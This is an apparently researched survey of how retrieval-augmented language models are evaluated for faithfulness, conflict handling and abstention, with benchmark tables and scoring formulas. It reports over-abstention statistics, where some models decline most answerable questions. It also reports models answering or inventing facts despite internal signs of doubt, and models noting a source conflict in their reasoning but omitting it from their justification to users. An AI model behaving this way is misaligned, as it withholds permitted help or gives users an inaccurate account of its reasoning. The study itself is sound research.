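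The researchers tested 18 models available by September 2024. These are some of the scores on the first two tasks:

| Model | Unanswerable | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 4.0% |

The two leading models nearly always noticed when documents disagreed, but missed about four in ten gaps. The instruction to look for conflicts lowered Claude's accuracy on normal texts from 90% to 85%.

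On the counterfactual task, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no text. When given a text meant to support a false answer, it gave that answer only 47.5% of the time. People scored 95% on a sample, so the texts were not hard to follow. Only 68.9% of the texts clearly contained the false answer, but models showed much the same drop on those. Most of GPT-4o's other answers presumably came from memory, despite the instruction to answer from the text.

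Errors on the unanswerable task are harder to interpret. A model that replies "carpooling" to the Dallas question may be answering from memory, or it may be wrongly trusting the 2015 figures, which nearly match the question.

The counterfactual score probably overstates how often models ignore ordinary documents, because few documents contradict something as well established as why wood floats. Luo and colleagues compared several sets of conflicting documents and found that models followed FaithEval's least often.

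### Whether using memory is a fault

When a model repeats a false claim from a supplied document, FaithEval scores the answer as correct, while ClashEval scores it as an error called context bias.

Ming and colleagues have in mind fields such as healthcare, finance and law, where an answer that departs from the supplied text can do serious harm. Wu, Wu and Zou want the model to weigh the document against what it learned in training. They cite Google's AI search summaries, which included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found mistaken or satirical pages.

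ClashEval also tests a simple way to choose between a model's answer from memory and its answer with the document. The system compares the model's confidence in each answer, adjusts for its tendency to be more confident when it has a document, and keeps the answer with the higher score. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but errors from keeping a wrong memory when the document was right rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Accuracy improved overall because most of the documents in ClashEval are false. The method could easily do more harm than good with a company's files, where most documents are presumably right.

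Luo and colleagues care more about whether the model tells the user that its sources conflict than about which source it chooses. A response could give the document's figure of 12 mg and add that the usual maximum is 30 mg. That seems the most useful reply for a doctor, although the 30 mg figure would count as unsupported under a strict test of faithfulness.

Another approach is to let the user decide. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, defined three needs, each expressed as an instruction in the prompt. For a question whose answer the model knows, the right response depends on both the need and the passages:

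| Need | Passage matches memory | Passage contradicts memory | Passages irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-exclusive | Shared answer | Passage's answer | "I don't know" |
| Context-first | Shared answer | Passage's answer | Answer from memory |
| Memory-first | Shared answer | Answer from memory | Answer from memory |

The strict rule of Adlakha and colleagues corresponds to the top row, while Joren and colleagues would accept the answer from memory in the last column.

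The researchers tested small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on three question sets. No model was right in all nine cells for more than 50% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B's score was sometimes close to zero. This measure is very demanding, since a model with a 92% chance of success in each cell would pass all nine only 47% of the time if the cells were independent.

Results on HotpotQA show where the models failed:

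- *Matching passages.* The context-exclusive instruction should have made no difference here, but it lowered accuracy by up to 12.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across all three question sets, 52% to 98% of a sample of these extra errors were replies of "I don't know", although the answer was in the prompt.
- *Contradicting passages.* Qwen2.5 did up to 20 points better under the context-exclusive instruction than under the other two, while Llama 3.1 did up to 10.2 points worse.
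- *Irrelevant passages.* Under the context-exclusive instruction, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell by up to 60.1 points as the number of passages grew, whereas Qwen2.5's hardly changed. Under the context-first and memory-first instructions, models often replied "no", "none" or "0" instead of using what they knew.

With all three kinds of passage combined, Qwen2.5 did best under the context-exclusive instruction, by at least 7.7 points. Llama 3.1 lost that advantage as the prompts got longer. Developers therefore can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another. Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested four models, all from 2024 and none of them commercial.

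### How ReDeEP separates the two sources

The text of an answer does not show its source, so some researchers examine the model's internal workings. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to measure separately how much a response draws on the passages and how much on stored knowledge.

A language model keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token, and each of its layers adds to that list in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the passages. Then a feed-forward network transforms the result. Earlier research suggests that some heads specialise in copying, and that feed-forward networks hold much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP computes a score for each step.

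The *external context score* measures use of the passages. For each token of the response and each attention head, the method

1. finds the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most attention,
2. averages the final-layer hidden states of those tokens into one vector $\mathbf{e}$,
3. compares $\mathbf{e}$ with the final-layer hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ of the response token, using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if the vectors point the same way:

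$$E = \frac{\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{e}\|\,\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

The *parametric knowledge score* measures how far a feed-forward network changes the model's prediction. The method converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token just before the network ($q_{\text{before}}$) and just after it ($q_{\text{after}}$), and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical:

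$$P = \mathrm{JSD}(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose the passage gives olanzapine's maximum dose as 30 mg, but the model's weights make 20 more likely. If a late feed-forward network shifts the prediction from "30" to "20", $P$ is high for that layer. If the model then writes "20", its hidden state should resemble the passage's "30" less closely, which lowers $E$.

Sun and colleagues compared supported and hallucinated responses by Llama-2-7B in RAGTruth, a collection in which annotators marked unsupported content. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores on the supported responses. In the later layers, the parametric scores were higher on the hallucinated ones. The detector adds up the scores from the heads and layers most closely linked to hallucination:

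$$H = \alpha \sum P - \beta \sum E$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and come from a regression. The response's hallucination score is the average of $H$ over all the tokens. A second version compares larger chunks of text instead of single tokens.

The table shows how well the detector worked on RAGTruth and on Dolly, a second set of tasks with accurate context. The measure is AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

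| Model that wrote the responses | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other method | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

ReDeEP came first in every column pair, but the table uses the better of its two versions each time, and two of its leads on RAGTruth are under 0.02. An AUC of 0.75 means it ranks one pair in four in the wrong order, which is too unreliable for deciding whether to show a particular answer. It also needs access to hidden states, so outsiders cannot run it on closed commercial models.

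The method assumes that the passages are accurate and relevant. If a model copied the birth date of Lincoln's son from a passage into an answer about Lincoln, its context score would presumably be high, and the detector would probably not flag the error.

A low context score may also occur because the model drifts away from the passages by continuing its own sentences, rather than because it answers from memory. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, traced each fragment of a response back to the text that contributed to it. They found that unsupported fragments depended less on the passages and more on what the model had just written.

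### Reading answerability before the model answers

ReDeEP examines a response while the model writes it or afterwards. *Knowing Before Answering* tests whether the model's hidden state indicates, before the first word, that the passages are insufficient. The study used 2,391 questions and replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the model could not rely on memory. It paired each question with three sets of five documents. One set contained the gold document, one contained only other retrieved documents, and one contained the gold document plus a copy with a different answer.

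They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer, to tell the three cases apart. Across 16 models it was right 69% to 91% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. When the researchers instead told the models to decline or report a conflict, most of them scored close to 33%, often because they answered everything. (The exception was gpt-oss-20b, whose best prompt matched the probe at 82%.)

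For some models, this shows that the hidden state carries a sign of insufficiency while the model answers anyway. Qwen3-4B declined 66% of the insufficient cases, averaged over four prompts, while the probe identified 87% of them. The largest model, OLMo 3.1 32B, had the opposite problem. It declined 97% of the insufficient cases, more than the 93% the probe identified, but handled only 41% of the answerable cases correctly, compared with the probe's 86%. Its hidden state indicated that the answer was present, but the model often failed to give it.

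The probe may be detecting something simpler than sufficiency. The three sets contain no gold document, one, or two nearly identical ones, so counting the documents that closely match the question might be enough to tell the sets apart. The researchers tried two classifiers that read only the text, and both scored below 37%, but one learned from word frequencies in the question and documents combined, which is a poor way to detect a match between them. A better comparison would be the word-matching method that Chen and colleagues tested, which works well only when the passages are unrelated to the question. Nobody has shown that the probe works on passages that discuss the right subject in detail but omit the one necessary fact.

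Without further training, four of the probes were right 84% to 92% of the time on RAGTruth. But their macro-F1, which weights the rare and common classes equally, was only 0.63 to 0.65, so they were probably much worse at recognising the rarer class.

Written reasoning provides more direct evidence that a model can detect a problem and leave it out of the answer. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict between document and memory substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification they gave the user. This finding is about contradictions, though, not missing information.

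### From correlation to cause

A detector can use an internal signal that correlates with errors even if nobody knows what causes the errors. The signal might cause them, result from them, or share a cause with them. For instance, a badly written passage could both lower the context score and lead to mistakes. The parametric score is also weak because it registers any change that a feed-forward network makes to the prediction, including changes related to grammar rather than facts. Sun and colleagues describe their scores as proxies.

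Changing the signal and measuring the effect is a better test. Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise, and separately multiplied the output of five feed-forward networks by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of supported responses more than the same changes to nearby parts of the model did. So the model needs these parts to work normally to write supported responses. But this doesn't show that they cause ordinary hallucinations, since a tenfold increase is far outside normal operation.

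In their second experiment, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever a token's hallucination score passed a threshold. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting responses on truthfulness, though the improvement was limited. This supports the idea that the balance between the copying heads and the feed-forward networks affects hallucination, but doesn't show how many errors that balance explains.

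The same researchers also checked where the model's attention went during hallucinations. In 77.5% of cases, it was strongest on the part of the document relevant to the error, so the model had usually found the right text but failed to use it. However, GPT-4o made these judgements too, and strong attention to a sentence does not prove that its content reached the later layers.

*Knowing Before Answering* tested for causation by copying the hidden state from one prompt into another with a different label. At later layers, the probes then tended to give the first prompt's label, and the model's output usually changed too. But copying the whole hidden state transfers information about the first prompt's question and documents as well as a judgement about sufficiency, and that information could change the output by itself.

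A successful probe does not show that the model has information an outside reader lacks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe of the hidden states after the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on word frequencies. But the probe had no advantage across questions over a fine-tuned language model that read the same visible text.

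## Scoring the decision to answer or abstain

A user can see whether a model answered or declined, but not what its hidden state contains. To score that decision, an evaluator needs to know whether the passages support an answer and whether the model gave one.

| | Model answers | Model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages support an answer** | Right or wrong answer | Over-abstention |
| **Passages do not support one** | Missed abstention | Correct abstention |

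The *missed-abstention rate* is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers, and the *over-abstention rate* is the share of answerable questions that it declines. ("Answerable" here means answerable from the supplied passages.) *Detection F1* combines recall $R$, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, with precision $P$, the share of its refusals that were justified:

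$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 70 of 100 questions are answerable. One system declines everything. Another answers everything and gets 56 right. A third, selective system answers 60 of the answerable questions and 9 of the unanswerable ones, and gets 52 right.

| System | Missed abstention | Over-abstention | Detection F1 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always declines | 0% | 100% | 0.46 | 0 |
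| Always answers | 100% | 0% | 0 | 56 |
| Selective | 30% | 14% | 0.69 | 52 |

Each of the two extreme systems has one error rate of zero. The selective system has the highest F1, but F1 depends on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If 80 of the 100 questions were unanswerable, a system that always declines would score 0.89, so F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are not comparable.

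### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

The system that always answers has the most right answers, 56 to the selective system's 52, so a test that counts only right answers would rank it first. Kalai and colleagues prove that any test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else creates the same incentive to guess. Abstaining always earns 0, while a guess earns more than 0 on average if it has any chance of being right. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

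Thakur and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, given no passages, guessed the correct answer to 19.8% of their unanswerable *Minecraft* questions, although its published training cut-off is earlier than all the pages that contain the answers. Plain accuracy would score these guesses higher than abstentions.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading scale may still rank that answer below a fair one that contains hallucinations.

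They propose charging for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score from answering is

$$p - k(1-p)$$

This is above zero only when

$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With $k = 4$ the threshold is 0.8, since a model that is right 80% of the time gains 0.8 points per question from its right answers and loses 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 from its wrong ones. With $k = 0$, which is plain accuracy, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. An evaluator who wants a threshold of $t$ sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

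With a penalty of 1, the invented selective system scores 35 points, the one that always answers scores 12, and the one that always declines scores 0. With a penalty of 4, they score −16, −120 and 0. The selective system does worse than the one that never answers because only 75% of its 69 answers were right, below the 80% needed to break even. It would have needed to answer fewer questions.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, as some human exams do, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. They also want the penalty added to established tests, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. If the penalty is unstated, the ranking of a model that answers readily and one that often abstains depends on a number that neither model was given.

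Their larger claim is that models keep hallucinating because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. The arithmetic shows that guessing raises expected scores on those tests, but the paper reports no experiment in which different grading produced a more honest model.

Penalty scoring also does not specify what counts as correct in RAG, so an evaluator has to decide this before choosing a penalty. When the prompt contains only the sentence naming the director of *Parasite*, the reply "1969" earns 1 point from a grader who checks only whether it is true, but loses $k$ points under the strict rule of Adlakha and colleagues.

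### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench*, the test on which GPT-4o declined so many answerable questions, also checks whether a model knows why it should decline. Muhamed and colleagues introduced one of six defects into each question or its passages:

- *Ambiguity*: the question asks when "the company" took control of India, and the passage mentions both the British and the Dutch East India Company.
- *Contradiction*: one sentence puts revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million.
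- *Missing information*: the question asks who the chief executive is, and the passage describes only the company's products.
- *False premise*: the question asks why the company's Mars division failed, and the company has no such division.
- *Wrong level of detail*: the question asks for the average salary of fifty employees, and the passage gives two salaries.
- *Non-factual question*: the question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passage gives only their dimensions.

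Each defect comes in three intensities. The model being tested should still answer at low intensity and decline at medium and high. A separate language model introduces the defects using a catalogue of 176 specific alterations, about ten for each combination of defect and intensity.

Four models wrote the altered cases, and a case entered the test only if all four approved it, because models are unreliable judges of their own work. The first of the two test sets has 1,600 cases based on Natural Questions, with one passage each. The second has 1,506 cases drawn from GaRAGe, another RAG test, with ten passages each. A human expert checked 180 cases from each set and passed 93.1% of those from the first and 88.3% of those from the second, so some of the labels are probably wrong, especially in the second set.

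The prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages or to output a code naming the defect. *Refusal accuracy* is the share of unanswerable cases in which the model declines and gives the right code. These are the results for six of the nine leading models:

| Model | One passage: over-abstention | One passage: missed abstention | One passage: refusal accuracy | Ten passages: over-abstention | Ten passages: missed abstention | Ten passages: refusal accuracy |
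|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 10.9% | 73.0% | 26.4% | 47.0% | 36.1% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 33.0% | 11.0% | 67.5% | 42.4% | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7% | 10.1% | 62.3% | 53.6% | 29.7% | 47.4% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 47.9% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 51.8% | 89.1% | 6.0% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.5% | 15.0% | 46.3% | 28.7% | 47.1% | 27.8% |

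The best refusal accuracy was 73.0% with one passage and 47.4% with ten. Refusal accuracy counts a refusal only if the model also gives the right code, so it can be much lower than the share of questions the model declined. GPT-4o, for example, declined 95.7% of the unanswerable questions and gave the right code in 54.1% of those refusals, so its refusal accuracy was 51.8% (0.957 × 0.541 = 0.518).

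The difference between declining and choosing the right code is clearest for questions at the wrong level of detail. With one passage, the nine leading models declined about 94% of these questions on average but used the right code for only 7.6%. In 82% of cases they reported missing information instead. That choice is defensible, because a passage that gives two salaries out of fifty lacks the information needed to calculate the average, and the instructions draw only a fine distinction between the two codes. The user gets the same refusal under either code unless the system acts on the code, for example by searching again when information is missing and asking the user a question when the query is ambiguous.

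Some of the low scores do come from models answering when they were meant to abstain. Given one passage, the nine models answered half of the ambiguous questions and 12% of the questions with missing information. Given ten passages, they answered 57% of the questions with missing information. Muhamed and colleagues found cases in which an irrelevant passage led the model to misread the question. Some unaltered passages may still have contained the answer, which would make answering correct.

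Detection F1 makes the models' decisions on the ten-passage set look better than they were. About 70% of the cases are unanswerable, so a program that always declined would score 0.82. The nine leading models all score lower, between 0.60 and 0.81 when F1 is calculated from the published rates. GPT-4o comes closest to 0.82 because it declines almost every case.

Its over-abstention rate of 62.8% on single passages is based on "answerable" questions that are the low-intensity cases, not the unaltered originals. Most of the prompt is also about reasons to refuse, which may make models more cautious than ordinary instructions would.

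Muhamed and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence. The models chose the highest level, "90–100% sure", for between 73% and 99% of responses. At this level, 68.5% of Claude 4 Sonnet's responses were correct, and only 40.6% of GPT-4.1's were. The incorrect responses include refusals with the wrong code, but confidence predicted correctness even less well for answers than for refusals. A model that used such estimates to apply the penalty rule with $k = 4$ would answer many questions that it should decline.

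### Larger models and longer reasoning

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed and colleagues tested three families of open models on single passages, and refusal accuracy improved with scale in two of them. It rose with every increase in size for OLMo-2, from 5.1% at 1 billion parameters to 19.3% at 32 billion, and about tripled for Llama 3.1 between 8 and 70 billion. Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size. According to the paper's abstract, neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance, but these results on scale are more mixed. They better support the paper's narrower claim that the ability to refuse and the ability to answer grow separately. Qwen's answer accuracy jumped from 13.0% to 56.1% between 4 and 7 billion parameters with no matching improvement in refusals. Part of the gain for larger OLMo and Llama models may come from handling the list of codes better.

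The reasoning result comes from one model. Claude 4 Sonnet had a refusal accuracy of 73.0% without extended reasoning, and 73.9%, 73.0% and 71.9% when it could use about 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens to reason. The standard error was 1.7 points, so these differences could easily be chance. The experiment is weak evidence about models that reason for much longer.

*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions about unsolved problems, questions with false premises, and problems that lack a necessary fact. Only some of the datasets supply a text to answer from, so the averages are not specific to RAG. On its main measure, abstention recall, Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion, so model size made almost no difference.

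Training for reasoning made a large difference, in the wrong direction:

| Original model | Version trained to reason | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The two models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable yet fail to abstain.

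OpenAI's o1, which also reasons before it answers, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. The harm may therefore come from how developers trained those two open models rather than from reasoning itself.

Thakur and colleagues' 2026 results for Google models show what reasoning can change when the prompt contains five retrieved passages:

| Model | Declined unanswerable | Attempted answerable | Average of the two | Answer accuracy |
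|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 93.3% | 85.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 83.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 73.7% | 96.0% | 84.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 95.1% | 83.2% | 76.2% |

(The average is calculated from the two columns before it.)

Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash answer much more often but hardly improved its decisions about when to answer. The newer Gemini 3 Flash gave more correct answers, but its decisions about when to answer were no better on average than those of the small Flash-Lite. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, and every unsuccessful attempt counted as wrong, reasoning raises Gemini 2.5 Flash's score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.7 points.

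None of these tests includes the strongest current models. The closest evidence is still Claude Opus 5.5's low abstention rate in the search experiment by Chandradevan and colleagues.

### Whether training can improve refusals

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that refusal is trainable. They compared versions of OLMo-2 before and after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses. At 7 billion parameters, refusal accuracy more than tripled, rising by 11.6 points. The paper's chart shows a fall of 4.0 points at 1 billion parameters and gains of 2.9 and 0.9 points at 13 and 32 billion, although the text describes improvements at every size. Training can therefore change refusals, but preference training improved answer accuracy more, by an average of 10.2 points compared with 2.8 for refusal accuracy.

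*AbstentionBench* tested another open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of its training. For the 70-billion-parameter version, average abstention recall was 49% for the base model, 57% after training on example responses, 67% after preference training and 66% after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. The one-point drop at the last stage fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about rewarding right answers, but it is weak support. Tülu's training data included examples from one of the sources used in the test, which may have inflated its gains.

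Recall fell on questions whose context lacked a necessary fact, a problem for RAG that the average does not show. The drop was sharp after training on example responses. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such questions. A model can therefore become worse at noticing that a document lacks necessary information even as it improves at declining to predict the future.

Training aimed directly at abstention does better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and then explain what made them unanswerable. On these questions, the model matched or beat much larger models without such training. Small interventions may also work. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains, and *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified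 Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports gains from rewarding efficient reasoning. However, a higher abstention rate alone would not show that these methods work.

### Recognising an abstention

All these rates depend on which responses count as abstentions. Suppose the prompt contains only the sentence naming the director of *Parasite*, and the model replies, "The passages don't give his birth year, but it was probably 1969." A search for "I don't know" would classify this as an answer. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention more broadly and would probably count the reply as one. The judge model in *RefusalBench* looks for a refusal code, so it would probably record an attempted answer.

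*AbstentionBench* also uses a judge model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. To check it, the researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half of them to refine the judge and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. GPT-4o was about as accurate in this role but stricter. When it called a response an abstention, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 86% for Llama. But it found only 77% of the abstentions, compared with Llama's 83%. Errors of this size could hide a difference of a few points between small and large models. They are unlikely to explain the drops of 20 and 28 points after reasoning training, although the hand-labelled sample contained no responses from reasoning models.

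More worryingly, the judge's prompt includes the label saying whether the model should have abstained, with a warning that the label may be wrong. Given this label, a judge could classify the same hedged response as an abstention when the question is unanswerable and as an answer when it is answerable, which would inflate models' scores on both kinds of question. Such a bias might help explain why the benchmark found that models rarely abstain when they shouldn't, while *RefusalBench* found high over-abstention rates. The different prompts and questions probably matter too. *AbstentionOPSD* reuses the judge prompt, so any such bias would carry over to its results.

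Evaluators must also choose which text to judge. When the *AbstentionBench* judge was given a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, it detected more abstentions but also mistook more answers for abstentions, because models often express doubt while working towards a definite answer. Users who see only the final answer don't see that doubt.

A fixed format avoids much of this. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) has models put either a short answer or "I don't know" in a marked slot, which a program can read without a judge. However, the format leaves no room for a hedge or a partial answer, and a weak model may fail to follow it, as Llama-2 did on NoMIRACL.

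Partial answers are a particular problem for scoring because they are often the best response. In Mohammadi's visa example, a good response answers the two parts that the text covers and says that the text doesn't settle whether healthcare is free. *AbstentionBench* can count such a response as an abstention, while a grader looking for a complete refusal would count it as an answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories.

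Scoring each part separately, as Mohammadi did, removes the need for a single label and also works with penalties. With $k = 4$, a model that gives two right answers and states the gap earns 2 points. If it instead asserts that healthcare is free, it scores −2, even with the same two right answers.

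## Measuring faithfulness by word overlap

When a model does answer, an evaluator still has to check whether the answer is right and whether the passages support it. The easiest way is to count the words that the response shares with the reference answer, to measure correctness, and with the supplied passages, to measure faithfulness.

### Why exact match and F1 fail

Question-answering tests have long relied on two scores. *Exact match* is 1 if the response is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. *F1*, applied here to words, gives partial credit. If the response has $n$ words, the reference has $r$, and they share $m$, then

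$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n + r}$$

In the One Direction example, the reference answer is "London, England". The sentence "One Direction are from London, England" has an exact match of 0 and an F1 of 2 × 2 / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Adding the remark about Mullingar lowers F1 to 0.36. Reference answers in Natural Questions average about two words, so a correct sentence of 20 words can't have an F1 much above 0.18.

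Adlakha and colleagues had graduate students judge 1,200 responses from their four models, all written with the gold passage among the retrieved ones, and the students found 961 correct. Only 22% of the correct responses got full marks on exact match, and only 39% had an F1 of at least 0.5. (The paper later gives 39% as the share that F1 missed, which can't be right, because the median F1 of the correct responses was 0.33.) Among correct responses with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were more elaborate than the reference. For example, when asked for the theater where the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist, Alpaca named the right theater, but also the composer and the city.

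Their remedy was recall, which looks only for the reference answer's words and so doesn't fall when a response gets longer. They compared each measure with the human verdicts by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Recall scored 0.60, F1 0.47 and exact match 0.27. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, scored 0.67. The choice of measure almost reverses the ranking of models on Natural Questions:

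| Model | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
| Alpaca | 8.8 | 19.5 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 0.6 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

FiD is a small model trained on each dataset's reference answers, so its answers are similarly terse. Llama-2 ranks last by exact match but first by recall.

Recall has the opposite bias. A response that names three cities gets full marks if one of them is the reference answer, and "not London, England" scores the same as "London, England". Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge the problem with negation but point out that models usually answer in the affirmative. Llama-2's lead of about one point over GPT-3.5 might be partly due to longer responses.

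The length problem also affects researchers who use overlap to label answers as hallucinated. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ROUGE-L, a version of F1 that counts the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order. Researchers commonly treat any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination. By the formula above, an answer more than about 5.7 times as long as the reference cannot reach 0.3, so with a two-word reference the limit is 11 words. In its experiments, every response over 100 tokens fell below the threshold, whether it was right or wrong. Repeating sentences in Mistral's answers to Google queries made a hallucination detector look better, raising its AUC from 0.852 to 0.964.

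The same paper reports that ROUGE's agreement with human judges was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a judge model. But the researchers chose the 200 answers to include many on which ROUGE and the judge model disagreed, so 0.142 understates ROUGE's agreement with humans on ordinary answers.

### From K-F1 to K-Precision

None of these scores can detect unsupported content, because they are calculated without the passages. An older measure, Knowledge-F1 (K-F1), uses the same F1 formula but compares the response with the passage instead of the reference answer.

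K-F1 is lower when a response leaves out parts of the supplied text, even though a good answer uses only the part that bears on the question. Suppose the supplied text is the two sentences from the *Parasite* example, "Parasite was directed by Bong Joon-ho" and "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969", which total 12 words, counting "Joon-ho" as one. The response "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969" uses six of them and adds nothing, yet its K-F1 is only 2 × 6 / (6 + 12) = 0.67. If the same sentence were in a 100-word passage, K-F1 would be 0.11, though the response would be equally faithful.

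Adlakha and colleagues therefore dropped the half of the formula that depends on the passage's length, which leaves K-Precision:

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{response words found in the passages}}{\text{all response words}}$$

The six-word response scores 100%, however long the passage is. "Bong Joon-ho, from Daegu, was born in 1969" has eight words, and the passages lack "from" and "Daegu", so it scores 6/8, or 75%. The lower score is correct because the passages don't mention the director's home town, even though it is true.

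### Checking the measures against people

To see which measure of faithfulness agrees with human judgment, the researchers used their sample of 600 responses to gold passages, 50 per model from each question set. They excluded the 56 whose passage was irrelevant, leaving 544. The annotators judged 85.3% of these fully supported by the passage, 9% partly supported and 5.7% not supported.

The partly supported responses tended to stay close to the passage's wording while changing details. For example, one passage gives dragonflies an average cruising speed of 9.9 miles per hour, but GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15". For the comparison with automatic measures, partly supported responses counted as unfaithful, like those with no support.

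| Measure | How it works | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | Says yes or no to whether the passage supports everything | 0.550 |
| K-Precision | Share of response words found in the passage | 0.498 |
| Q² | Writes questions about the response, answers them from the passage and compares the answers | 0.289 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | Same prompt as GPT-4 | 0.239 |
| FaithCritic | Classifier trained to spot hallucinations in dialogue | 0.113 |
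| K-F1 | F1 between response and passage | −0.103 |

Counting overlapping words came close to GPT-4 and beat every other model-based method in the study. The gap between the two is small for a sample with only about 80 unfaithful responses. Today's judge models are much stronger than GPT-3.5, so its low score is weak evidence of how they would perform.

K-F1's negative correlation means that faithful responses tended to score slightly lower. This is probably because longer responses cover more of the passage, which raises K-F1, but also have more room for unsupported claims. The share of the passage's words that the response covers, which K-F1 includes and K-Precision does not, had an even more negative correlation of −0.139.

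### What a correlation near 0.5 means

A correlation of 0.498 looks mediocre, but K-Precision could not have reached 1 on this sample unless many responses had identical scores. People gave only two verdicts, and 85.3% of them were the same. If every response had a different score, even a perfect ordering, with all the faithful responses above all the unfaithful ones, would have a Spearman correlation of only

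$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.853 \times 0.147} \approx 0.61$$

By the same arithmetic, 0.498 corresponds to an AUC of at most 0.91, so K-Precision would rank the faithful response higher in at most about nine in ten pairs. (GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, for which a perfect score is 1, so its 0.550 is not strictly comparable.)

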